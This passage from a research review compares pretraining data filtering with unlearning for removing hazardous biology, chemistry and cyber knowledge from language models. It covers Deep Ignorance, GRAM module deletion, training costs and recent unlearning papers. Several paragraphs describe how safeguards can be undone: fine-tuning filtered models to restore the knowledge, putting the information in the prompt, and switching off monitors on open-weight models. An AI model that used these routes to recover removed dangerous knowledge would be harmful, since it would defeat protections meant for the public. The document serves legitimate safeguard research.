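Wei's first reason was that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. The other reason was that models increasingly look things up. Anthropic had also tried filtering out data that helps a model do its own research, but did not find this reassuring enough.

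O'Brien welcomed the account but asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, which had prevented most of the damage to neighbouring knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien also asked whether the company had tested the models on textbook questions or on realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether it had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

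A filter can be imprecise because it removes the wrong documents, as the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* often did. Better classifiers should reduce this problem, and so should labelling individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford do. But filtering could also fail with perfect labels, if a capable model can work out the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology. No improvement to the classifier would fix that. Wei's description of small effects from narrow filtering is compatible with either problem.

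Wei gave no figures, so the statement is weak evidence about how well a good filter would work. It fits the published result from Chen and colleagues, whose filter removed only a third of their model's advantage over random guessing. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* worked better, but it was tested on a small model that could not search the web, so both sides could be right about the models they tested.

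The argument about web search is strongest for closed models. Even if a filter were perfect, a model could find a paper it removed online, so the company would still need a monitor to stop the model from helping. With a good enough monitor, the filter would add little. But an open-weight model runs on the user's own computer, where the user can switch off any monitor. O'Brien argued that developers of closed models can debate the harm to science only because they have other safeguards.

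O'Brien is not confident that filtering will be enough for open models either. In a separate post, O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, even though attackers can still fine-tune the model or put the information in the prompt. Aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will stop working as models improve. O'Brien and Wei agree that filtering can't protect a very capable model by itself. They disagree mostly about whether filtering is worth having as one layer among several.

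### One model for the public and another for scientists

Wei objected partly because filtering takes useful knowledge away from everyone, including the scientists who need it. O'Brien suggested selling a filtered model to the public and giving registered biologists a copy further pretrained on the removed text. The extra training would probably cost far less than a second full pretraining run, since even the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than a tenth of the documents.

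Anthropic and the company AE Studio have tested GRAM, another way to get several versions of a model from one training run. In the post on this work, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Like selective gradient masking, GRAM confines what the model learns about a subject to weights that the developer can delete. It adds neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive subject. The developer can then delete the virology module from the public version and leave it in for a biosecurity laboratory.

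The researchers used four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Each module can be turned on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would take a separate run for each version.

The researchers repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. At every size, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the difference between keeping and deleting a module grew with model size. The two methods also held up about equally well when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. An unlearning method they tried for comparison was easy to reverse.

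This is some evidence that removing a subject during pretraining does not get harder as models grow, at least up to 5 billion parameters. However, the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help someone do. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. It also says some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate.

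Settling the dispute would require training pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several much larger sizes and testing them on realistic tasks. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, had wanted to study how the effects of filtering change with scale but lacked the compute. Training a model ten times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, with the same number of tokens per parameter, would take a hundred times the computation. That is about 1.6 million GPU-hours, or $4.3 million at the October 2026 rental price, and the unfiltered model would cost the same again.

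### Experiments on released filtered models

Smaller questions have become much cheaper to study because EleutherAI published both the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. A university group can now download a pair that would cost about $86,000 to pretrain, and attacking the filtered model then costs no more than attacking an unlearned one.

Rosati and colleagues did this in 2026 for the retest that cast doubt on the filtered model's advantage. Their three short fine-tuning runs would take about three GPU-hours in total on H200s, or about $11 in rental costs, if each step used as much text as a step in the original attack. The retest raised a serious objection to the main finding of a project with a $476,000 pretraining contract.

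Researchers can attack EleutherAI's released models, apply unlearning to them or look for traces of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, but they can use these models to study only the filters EleutherAI chose. Changing a filter requires repeating at least the annealing stage, and testing a filter that works on single tokens throughout training would require pretraining a new model.

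The release also provides a test of the compute explanation. If the cost of compute kept unlearning researchers from comparing their methods with filtering, such comparisons should have become common once someone else had trained and released the models.

### Unlearning papers after *Deep Ignorance*

In at least one clear case, it did not. In May 2026, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau proposed a new version of RMU in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. It constrains the direction of a model's activations but not their size, and it adjusts the balance between forgetting and retaining during training, so the researcher doesn't have to set it by hand.

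Atil and colleagues tested the method with the WMDP benchmark on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, a size they chose because of their "limited compute budget". They scored each model by

score = forgetting × retained general knowledge

with both quantities adjusted for random guessing. A model that forgets everything, including its general knowledge, therefore scores zero. On Olmo 3 7B the new method scored 0.35 and RMU 0.28. On Mistral 7B the scores were 0.43 and 0.40. On Llama 3.1 8B the new method scored 0.00, while the original model, with nothing unlearned, scored 0.29.

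The paper opens by observing that models learn dangerous knowledge during pretraining, but neither the introduction nor the review of related work mentions keeping it out of the data. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model is about the same size as the four that Atil and colleagues used. Applying their method to it and comparing the result with its filtered versions would have taken little more than a fifth unlearning experiment. The filtered models would have been a better guide to what an ignorant model scores than the 25% expected from guessing, though not an exact reference, because EleutherAI removed much more than the WMDP papers.

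Limited compute is a poor explanation for why Atil and colleagues left out this comparison. They may have preferred models used in other unlearning papers, or may not have thought of filtering as an alternative to their method.

Other recent papers give reasons for unlearning that filtering can't address as easily. Kale and Harris point to data that developers can't control and to concepts with legitimate uses. Their test material fits the second reason. The most common concepts among its 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples are cybersecurity and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), and they deliberately left out narrow, inherently malicious activities such as bioterrorism. Filtering is least suitable for concepts like the first two, because most text about cybersecurity is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Kale and Harris nonetheless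 call unlearning "a candidate, not a settled solution".

Xu and colleagues, who reviewed work up to August 2026, justify unlearning mainly on grounds of privacy, copyright and the right to have data deleted. They extend unlearning to AI agents, which may keep a user's personal details in long-term memory, search indexes and temporary files as well as in the model's weights. Some of this information reaches the system only after training, so no pretraining filter could have removed it, and the filtering results do not affect this part of the case for unlearning.

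Developers' disclosures about filtering weaken the case for using unlearning on specialist knowledge, such as virology, when a developer is about to pretrain a model anyway. Atil and colleagues work on this kind of knowledge, but their paper's introduction could have been much the same in 2024.

Three papers can't represent the whole unlearning literature, and nobody seems to have counted how many recent ones compare their methods with filtering. But researchers have clearly kept working on unlearning rather than abandoning it for filtering. They have added a small line of pretraining research to a much larger one on finished models. The two overlap mostly in the pretraining work, where Shilov and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and the GRAM team all included an unlearning method in their comparisons. Unlearning researchers have had less reason to compare their methods with filtering, since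 they can still publish a new method by showing that it beats RMU.
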